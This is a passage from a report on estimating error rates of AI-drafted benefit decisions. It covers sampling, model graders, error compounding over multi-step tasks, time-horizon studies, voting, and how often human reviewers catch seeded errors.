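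In a stratified sample, the office divides the claims into groups, called strata, and samples each group separately. It might check 80 drafts for self-employed claimants and 120 for everyone else. Say it finds severe errors in 8 of the 80 (10%) and in 1 of the 120 (0.8%). Adding these up to 9 in 200, or 4.5%, would be wrong, because the sample contains far more self-employed claimants than the caseload does. The office has to weight each rate by the group's share of all claims:

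0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.83% = 1.75%

The main benefit is a better estimate for the risky group. The interval for 8 in 80 is about 4% to 19%, whereas 2 in 20 would have given 1% to 32%. The overall rate is only slightly more certain, since most of the remaining doubt comes from that single error among the other 90% of claims. The office can't stop sampling the group it considers safe, because it would then have no evidence that the group is safe, and a modest error rate among 2,700 claims can produce a larger number of severe errors than a high rate among 300.

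Staff can also search for severe errors directly, for example by looking through successful appeals or unusually large awards. This helps them learn what goes wrong and improve the definition of an error, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows what share of all severe errors the search would find.

### Using a model to grade most of the sample

A language model can check thousands of drafts every quarter, which is more than two people can manage. Most large benchmarks already use models as graders. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna to grade AA-Omniscience. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles and scores the summaries with its own detector, HHEM. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

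The result is the share of summaries that the detector marks, which may differ from the share that contain errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* reports that detectors like HHEM perform poorly on FaithBench, a difficult set of human-annotated summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents an alternative called FaithJudge, in which the grading model first reads a few human-annotated summaries of the same article. Its verdicts match human judgments much more often.

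Even a good grader has some bias, and an office can measure it by having people check a random part of the sample. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

grader's rate in the large sample + (people's rate − grader's rate in the small sample)

Suppose the grader marks as faulty 6% of 3,000 drafts that no person has checked. In a separate random sample of 200 drafts, people find 10 faulty (5%) and the grader marks 11 (5.5%). The grader's rate in the sample is half a percentage point too high, so the corrected estimate for the 3,000 drafts is 6% − 0.5% = 5.5%.

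How much this helps depends on how often the grader and the people disagree about individual drafts. If they disagree on only 3 of the 200, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for the 200 human checks alone. Matching that 1.9-point margin by hand would require checking about 500 drafts. If they disagree on 8, the margin is about 2.9 points, barely better than without the grader. Eight disagreements in 200 is still 96% agreement, so a grader can agree with people on most drafts and still be of little use for measuring rare errors.

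The correction works only if people check a random sample of all the drafts. If they check only the drafts that the grader marked, where most of the errors are, they will find the grader's false alarms but none of the errors it missed, and the corrected rate will be too low.

The estimate also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If neither the people nor the grader check for missing deductions, they will agree on drafts that omit them, and the estimate will not count those omissions. People who see the grader's verdict before giving their own may follow it, which makes the grader seem more accurate than it is.

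The formula works poorly for very rare errors. If people and the grader agree on all 200 drafts, it treats the grader as perfect and gives a very narrow interval. But by the rule of three, they could still disagree on up to 1.5% of all drafts, which is three times the rate of an error that occurs in 0.5% of cases. The office then has to check more drafts by hand, preferably in the strata where it expects the severe errors.

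An office that compares two models needs to correct for the grader's errors separately for each, because the grader may be more lenient with one of them. This could happen in Harvey LAB-AA, where GPT-6 Sol checks the work of models from its own family for hallucinations. Artificial Analysis found very little bias towards their own families in the three models that grade work against the criteria, but they do a different job, so that result may not apply to the hallucination check.

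### When the figure stops being valid

An error rate applies only to the combination of model, instructions and cases it was measured on. A newer model can be more accurate and still give more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the new model also attempted more of the questions it couldn't answer, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The net score stayed the same, so a buyer who looked only at that score would have seen no change.

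A new prompt can matter even more, as it did in Asgari and colleagues' experiments. The office needs a new sample after changing the model or prompt. It also needs a new human-checked sample after changing the grader, because the old correction was based on the old grader's bias. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three tests in August 2026, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points though the model had not changed.

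The mix of cases can change without anyone deciding it should. In late 2025, Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer articles and for more complex ones. The leading models' rates were much higher after it moved to a harder collection. The error rate in the benefits office would rise in the same way if more self-employed people applied.

Here the stratified sample is useful again. If self-employed claimants go from 10% to 30% of the caseload and the rate within each group stays the same, the rate of severe errors becomes

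0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.83% = 3.6%

That is about twice the earlier 1.75%, and the office can calculate it without checking another draft. The office can't do this for a change that affects the errors within a group, such as a new rule on how to count business expenses.

A supplier may update the model behind a product, or change its hidden instructions, without changing the screen that caseworkers see. The office should ask the supplier to announce such changes, and should store the model version and the prompt with every draft so that it can tell which drafts an error rate covers.

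## How errors build up when steps depend on each other

When each step uses the result of an earlier one, one error can make every later result wrong. If the model misreads a payslip, it gets the award wrong even if it then picks the right rule and does every sum correctly. The finished draft therefore has a higher error rate than any single step. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much higher, and experiments on long tasks show where that estimate is wrong.

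### Multiplying the steps

If a step is right with probability p, two such steps are both right with probability p × p, and n steps are all right with probability

pⁿ

To find the number of steps at which success falls to a level s, set pⁿ = s and take the logarithm of both sides:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Error rate per step | Chance that 4 steps are right | Chance that 20 steps are right | Steps until success falls to 95% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
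|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 1 | 14 |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 5 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 51 | 693 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in step accuracy can matter a great deal. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete a chain ten times as long.

If the steps have different error rates, their chances of success still multiply. For the benefits office, this gives

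0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951

so about 4.9% of drafts are faulty, or 49 of the month's 1,000. Adding the four error rates gives nearly the same answer, 5%, because two errors rarely fall on the same claim when the rates are this low. Halving the error rate for reading documents would save about ten faulty drafts a month, and halving any of the other three would save about five. The errors multiply only within a claim. A mistake in one claim doesn't affect the next, so 1,000 claims of four steps each are not a chain of 4,000 steps.

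The formula pⁿ assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, errors at different steps are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier error. The benefits office has dropped the first assumption by using a separate rate for each step, but those rates could change if the process became longer.

Independence is harder to check. Even if the office tests each step on its own with correct inputs, the same difficult claims may cause errors at several steps. The share of faulty drafts could be as low as 2%, if every claim that goes wrong at a later step is also one that the model misreads, or as high as 5%, if no claim goes wrong twice. With four reliable steps, this range is narrow enough to plan with. Over 100 steps with a 1% error rate each, the formula for independent errors gives 63% faulty results, but the actual share could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

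### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds that to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer directly, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

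The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total did not cause the rise. The growing length of the text could have caused it, or the model's earlier errors in that text could have made new ones more likely.

To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and made a chosen share of them wrong. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

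Models that reason before answering largely avoided the problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the program removes earlier reasoning from the text, so the model starts each turn fresh. Hiding older turns also helped models that do not reason.

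Self-conditioning is therefore probably less of a problem with current reasoning models than with older ones. However, the reasoning models in this experiment didn't refer back to their earlier answers, whereas in many office processes a later step has to use an earlier result. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) examined what happens when one model passes outdated results to another along with enough evidence to solve the task. More capable models relied less on the outdated results because they compared them with current ones. When the models had nothing to compare them with, the outdated results made every model perform worse. By the same reasoning, the step that calculates the award should have access to the payslip as well as the figure an earlier step took from it.

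Longer tasks can also produce errors that short ones rarely do. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models on tasks that they lengthened in stages. As the tasks grew, failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting a condition from the original instructions, became dominant. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with human labels on 40 runs (κ = 0.84). An office that tests each step separately would miss most of these errors, because a single step requires little planning or memory.

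### How success falls as tasks get longer

Many tasks don't divide into countable steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Both describe how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

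In March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. It also says METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

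Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given success so far. If it is constant, success halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance does with every half-life. With T as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

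2^(−t/T)

The pⁿ formula can also be applied with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the measured 15.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter k:

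2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and declines as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to an AI agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
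| 1/10 of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The correction raises the expected success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. The lower estimates matter more for most offices, which will mostly use models on tasks well below the horizon because a process that fails half the time is of little use to them.

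The hazard can decline even if a model doesn't become more careful as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 20%. The average risk is 10.5% at the first step, but most of the hard tasks soon fail, and by the tenth step the average among the surviving tasks is only 3.4%. This may also explain why the hazard falls in METR's data even though self-conditioning makes it rise within a single task. Ord had suggested a similar explanation for the human curve, which combines people of different ability.

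METR's repeated runs support this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded around 50% of the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% average is therefore a poor guide to the risk on a particular task. A second attempt would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks the model always fails.

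None of these curves gives a reliable estimate of very high success rates. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard would put the 99% horizon at about 9 minutes. With k at 0.6, it would be 31 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon of roughly ten minutes, about twenty times the 31-second estimate. Ord concludes that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. An office that needs 99% accuracy on a five-minute step has to measure that step directly.

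The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so a minute of human time does not always add the same amount of risk.

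Success rates on METR's tasks may also overstate success in ordinary work, where instructions are less clear and a program often can't check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons implied by METR's trend with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

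### Whether later steps repair earlier errors

The third assumption, that an error is never repaired, is too pessimistic, but the evidence for how often models correct themselves is thin. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the errors and judged whether a later step corrected each one. It found errors in 84% of the runs. Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps and corrected every error in 14% of the runs that contained any, but in only 3% of such runs on the harder benchmark.

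If the same 19% applied to the benefits office, the share of faulty drafts would fall from 4.9% to about 4.2%. It would not fall further because no later step can repair a drafting error. The leading models of late 2026 probably recover more often than Qwen3-8B, but an office shouldn't assume a recovery rate without measuring it.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that having a model correct its own work does not reliably improve its reasoning unless it gets outside information, such as the result of running a program. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, the reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the added checks made them reach the limit on how much text they could process, and their accuracy then collapsed.

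A separate checker can also do harm by rejecting good work. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), a system called Jev decided whether a model's answer to a spreadsheet task was acceptable or needed more work. Jev raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered that of the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.9% to 81.1%. It also lowered the rates of the four other models tested. In one case, Jev rightly rejected a cell where GPT-5.4 mini had entered a formula instead of the required value. In another case, it rejected cells that GPT-6.1 Sol had left blank on purpose.

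The net effect of such a check is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. GPT-5.4 mini started with 40 wrong answers in 100, so there were many to correct. GPT-6.1 Sol started with only 12, and a false alarm could turn any of its 88 right answers into a wrong one.

### Damage over successive edits

Errors can also build up in a document that a model edits many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this damage without needing hand-written correct answers. They had a model change a document and then, in a new session, reverse the change. For example, the model might split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense and then merge the files again. A perfect model would reproduce the original. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and compared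 the result with the original using a scoring program written for each kind of document. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work.

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. The table compares their actual scores with the scores they would have had if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Expected after 20 edits at the same rate | Measured after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
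|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

The damage grew more slowly than the simple formula predicts, but it kept growing. In a longer test, GPT 5.4 had 73% of the content intact after 20 edits and 59% after 100. The first edits were also a poor guide to which model would preserve more content later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both had about 91% intact after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 had 48% and Kimi K2.5 had 64%.

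Most of the loss came from a few sudden failures. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points, and these failures accounted for more than 80% of the loss in all three leading models. Between these failures, the document often came through almost unchanged, so someone who checks only the first few versions may see nothing wrong. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the stronger ones mostly altered it, which is probably harder to notice because nothing is missing.

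The loss depended heavily on the material. Of the 19 models, 17 handled Python code with practically no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. After 20 edits by GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens were 91% intact, compared with 60% for documents of about 10,000 tokens. Giving the models tools for editing files and running code made the results slightly worse, although the set-up was basic. Newer models will probably do better, since scores rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 72% for GPT 5.4 in 16 months.

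### Voting at each step

One way to stop errors from building up is to run each step several times and pass on the majority answer. If a single run is wrong with probability e and the runs err independently, the chance that at least two of three runs are wrong is

3e² − 2e³

With three runs per step, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%, and with five runs it falls to 0.001%. In the benefits office, three runs per step would reduce faulty drafts from 49 a month to about 2.

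Voting after each step works much better than voting at the end of a long process. Over 100 steps with a 1% error rate at each step, a single run is right only 37% of the time. With three complete runs and a vote on the final results, at least two runs are right only 30% of the time. With three attempts at each step and a vote after every one, the final result is right 97% of the time for about the same amount of computing, because each vote can remove an error before later steps use it.

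These calculations assume that errors are independent, but voting does not remove systematic errors. If half of the errors at each step in the benefits office are systematic, running each step three times will still leave about 25 faulty drafts a month. In a longer chain with a 1% error rate per step, where half of the errors are systematic, the chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps without voting and after 138 at best with it.

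In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, voting at every turn improved Gemma3 12B's accuracy only slightly, and much less than step-by-step reasoning did. Voting probably helped so little because the samples shared errors, since they all came from the same model and history.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits an award in pounds better than a letter, which can be correctly worded in many ways. It protects only against errors that arise in the step being voted on. If the model has misread a payslip, three runs of the calculation will all use the same wrong income and produce the same wrong award. A program or a caseworker can catch the mistake by comparing the income with the payslip.

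## How many errors human reviewers catch

The benefits office assumes that a full review catches 70% of faulty drafts. In studies, the figure ranges from about 30% to nearly 90%, and much of the difference seems to come from the kind of error. Most of these studies use seeded errors, which researchers put into an output so that they know how many there are.

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors deliberately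 inserted in three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given partly faulty ones. Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with partly faulty ones.

The averages for the second group include three cases in which its recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in only about 62% of the three cases with faulty recommendations, because the average of 90.5% and 62% is about 76%.

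The 62% figure doesn't measure how often doctors caught errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may have reached the right diagnosis without seeing the error. Others may have rejected a wrong recommendation but chosen a different wrong diagnosis. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the gap came from faulty advice misleading one group and how much came from good advice helping the other.

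The doctors were still susceptible to faulty advice after the training. The training may have helped, but the trial could not show whether it did because it had no untrained group for comparison. Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors, in which cues about the reliability of each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 percentage points.

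### Checking values against a table

Much office review is simpler than diagnosis, because the reviewer only has to compare a value in the draft with the document it came from. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and judged whether values attributed to an AI were correct. The researchers wrote the values themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes language models had made in earlier work. Each participant checked ten values, but only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven were wrong.

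Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke the rules on what to count, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. In another table, the value was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, and the other 79% wrongly flagged it as an error.

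Review therefore changes the mix of errors as well as their number. In the benefits office, the model misreads the documents in about 20 cases a month and picks the wrong rule in about 10. If caseworkers caught 77% of the misreadings and 31% of the wrong rules, about 5 misreadings and 7 wrong rules would escape. Rule errors would then outnumber misreadings in issued decisions, although they were half as common in the drafts. The real difference is probably smaller, because caseworkers know their rules better than people who have just read a short tutorial.

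Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to mark a value as wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark it, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type corrections marked fewer values as wrong, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

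The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to report problems without making them worse at telling correct items from incorrect ones. Psychologists call this a shift in the response criterion, the amount of evidence someone needs before reporting a problem. The shift would matter in the benefits office even if accuracy stayed the same, because a missed error takes up 300 minutes of staff time and a false alarm usually takes up far less.

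An accuracy of 66% to 68% is only 9 to 11 percentage points higher than a reviewer would have achieved by rejecting all seven values, which would have been right for four of them (57%). Accepting all seven would have been right for three (43%).

Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance. A week before the task, fewer than half of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Among them, sceptics caught more errors than people with a more favourable view and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so other differences between these people may explain part of the result. Participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those who liked AI most.

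A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or participants may already have been doing their best. More money would not have helped someone who didn't understand the counting rules. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 seconds on correct ones, so the time they took was not a useful sign of whether a value was wrong.

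### Errors in drafts for patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to answer 18 patient messages with the help of AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the doctors corrected them before submitting their replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors caught about 33% of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

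In a survey, 90% of the doctors nonetheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. A reviewer who misses an error has no reason to lower their opinion of the tool, so reviewers' opinions of the output are a poor measure of how many errors they miss.

If reviewers caught 33% of faulty drafts, the benefits office would issue about 33 of its 49 faulty drafts each month, compared with 15 at the assumed 70%. But the 33% comes from only four drafts, and a different four errors could have given a very different result.

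Reviewers did better at catching an invented procedure in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 AI-written drafts found one invented statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The removal rate was 83%, but with only six doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%.

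The audit also found six omissions, but these are harder to interpret. Of 36 notes that the same six doctors had written by hand, 21 left out the same information. Many of the omissions may therefore have been too unimportant to count as errors.

*For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, suggests that important omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements. It also cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, the catch rate was about 88%. The rate may be high partly because a misheard word often produces an odd sentence, whereas a language model's errors usually fit the text around them.

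In law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked students how thoroughly they verify AI output. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5 on a verification scale, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. The paper suggests that people start checking after a bad experience. The reverse is also possible, because students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones. The survey doesn't provide a catch rate, because it recorded how thoroughly students said they checked, not how many errors they found.

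### When people make good output worse

Reviewers can also make good output worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, such as evaluating supplier contracts, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. For analysis and writing tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also had answers graded that the models produced without human help.

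People working alone averaged 3.5 on these tasks, and people with a model averaged 4.3. Model quality had no detectable effect on the 4.3 average. Weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, and people improved on their answers. The strongest scored about 5 to 6 on their own, but people using them still averaged about 4.3, so the human contribution apparently lowered the grade by about one point.

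Merali concludes that people can improve output only when it is not much better than their own work, and that they lower the quality of the best output towards their own level. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with a chatbot did no better than doctors without one, although the model alone scored higher than either group.

Merali's experiment measured the quality of assisted work, not how well people detect errors. Participants had a task and a chatbot they could use as much or as little as they liked, rather than a finished draft to correct. Some of the loss may therefore have come from vague requests, or from people writing most of the text themselves, rather than from bad edits to good answers. Merali also suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough, although double pay for grades of 5 or more gave participants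 a reason to aim higher than the average they reached.

For a review process, the result is mainly a warning about edits that nobody needed, which the escaped-error rate q(1 − s) leaves out. If reviewers introduce an error into a share h of the sound drafts, the share of faulty decisions becomes

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)h

If 4.9% of drafts are faulty (q) and caseworkers catch 70% of those (s), about 1.5% of decisions are faulty, assuming caseworkers spoil no sound drafts (h). If they spoil 1% of sound drafts, the total rises to 2.4%. If the model then improves until q is 1% while s and h stay the same, review would remove 7 errors a month from the 1,000 drafts but add about 10, so the office would issue more faulty decisions with review than without it.

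### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task, in which some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants missed events that the computer failed to report, and sometimes followed its recommendations even when the instruments clearly contradicted them. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

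A caseworker reviewing an AI draft may accept a wrong figure because it is in the draft, or overlook a deduction because the draft doesn't mention it. Similarly, researchers who let an AI highlight the key passages of an article may pay less attention to the rest, according to Macnamara's *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*.

One explanation for missed errors is that attention is limited. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and concluded that over-reliance depends on how people divide their attention. If a system is usually right and there is other work to do, checking it less is a reasonable way to save effort, until it makes a mistake. The effort needed to check an answer matters too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance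 when verifying an answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch, but can increase it otherwise.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. Reviewers have to open a cited source to know whether it supports the claim, and telling them that they are responsible for the result may not be enough to make them check. Macnamara mentions research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions.

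People also become less attentive during long, monotonous tasks, a problem called loss of vigilance. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, observers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed a larger share of the jumps after the first half hour.

Vigilance experiments are an imperfect comparison for document review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in those experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A draft letter also stays in view, so a tired caseworker can reread a line. The greater danger is probably that they stop too early and approve the letter without opening the payslip.

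### Whether reviewers catch fewer errors when errors are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated airport baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

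Part of the explanation is that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, so both hits and false alarms fall, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. Beck and colleagues found the same shift in the response criterion when objecting took more work. People who rarely see a target also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Habit may contribute too, because someone who has pressed "no target" a hundred times in a row may press it again before they finish looking.

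If the effect also applies to text, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. But the evidence above comes from searches of images and scenes, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), also deals with visual search. Document review may show a similar effect, because a caseworker who has approved a hundred sound drafts may expect the next one to be sound, skip the comparison with the payslip and click "approve" out of habit. But someone who has to check each figure against its source can't stop as early as someone who scans an X-ray for anything suspicious.

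*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues) studied 577 people working with an AI that drew diagrams and made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People who saw more errors used it less, which suggests that users rely on AI more when it makes fewer errors. However, how often people used the AI doesn't show how many errors they caught, since someone can use a tool often and still check it carefully.

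In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three values were either all correct or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how well people checked the other seven. But three values may be too few to change anyone's expectations. Errors were also never rare, since 40% of all the values a participant saw were wrong even when the first three were correct.

The catch rate could also fall as models improve, because a better model may stop making the errors that are easy to see before it stops making the others. If it no longer swapped digits or read the wrong column but still misapplied rules, the catch rate in Beck and colleagues' task would fall towards 31%, even if every participant worked as carefully as before.

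A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers miss more errors. The table compares the benefits office's current model with a better one that makes errors in 1% of cases. The 40% catch rate is assumed for illustration.

| | Faulty drafts a month | Caught | Escaped | Drafts read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, 70% catch rate | 49 | 34 | 15 | 29 |
| Better model, 70% catch rate | 10 | 7 | 3 | 143 |
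| Better model, 40% catch rate | 10 | 4 | 6 | 250 |

Fewer errors escape with the better model even if the catch rate falls to 40%. If reviewers caught nothing, 10 errors would escape, compared with 15 now. Participants in the baggage experiment also missed far fewer targets in total when targets became fifty times rarer, because the miss rate rose only fourfold. A falling catch rate mainly means that reviewers catch fewer errors for the same effort. At 40%, caseworkers would read 250 drafts for every error they caught, nearly nine times as many as now.

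### Catch rates compared

The next table gives the catch rates from the studies above. It leaves out the trial of 44 doctors and Merali's experiment, which measured the quality of the final work.

| Task | Reviewers | Kind of error | Share of items with an error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting replies to patients | 20 primary care doctors | Factual errors and harmful omissions | 22% | 33% |
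| Checking emissions values | People recruited online | Spelling errors, such as swapped digits | 57% for all types together | 82% |
| Checking emissions values | People recruited online | Value from the wrong year or category | 57% for all types together | 77% |
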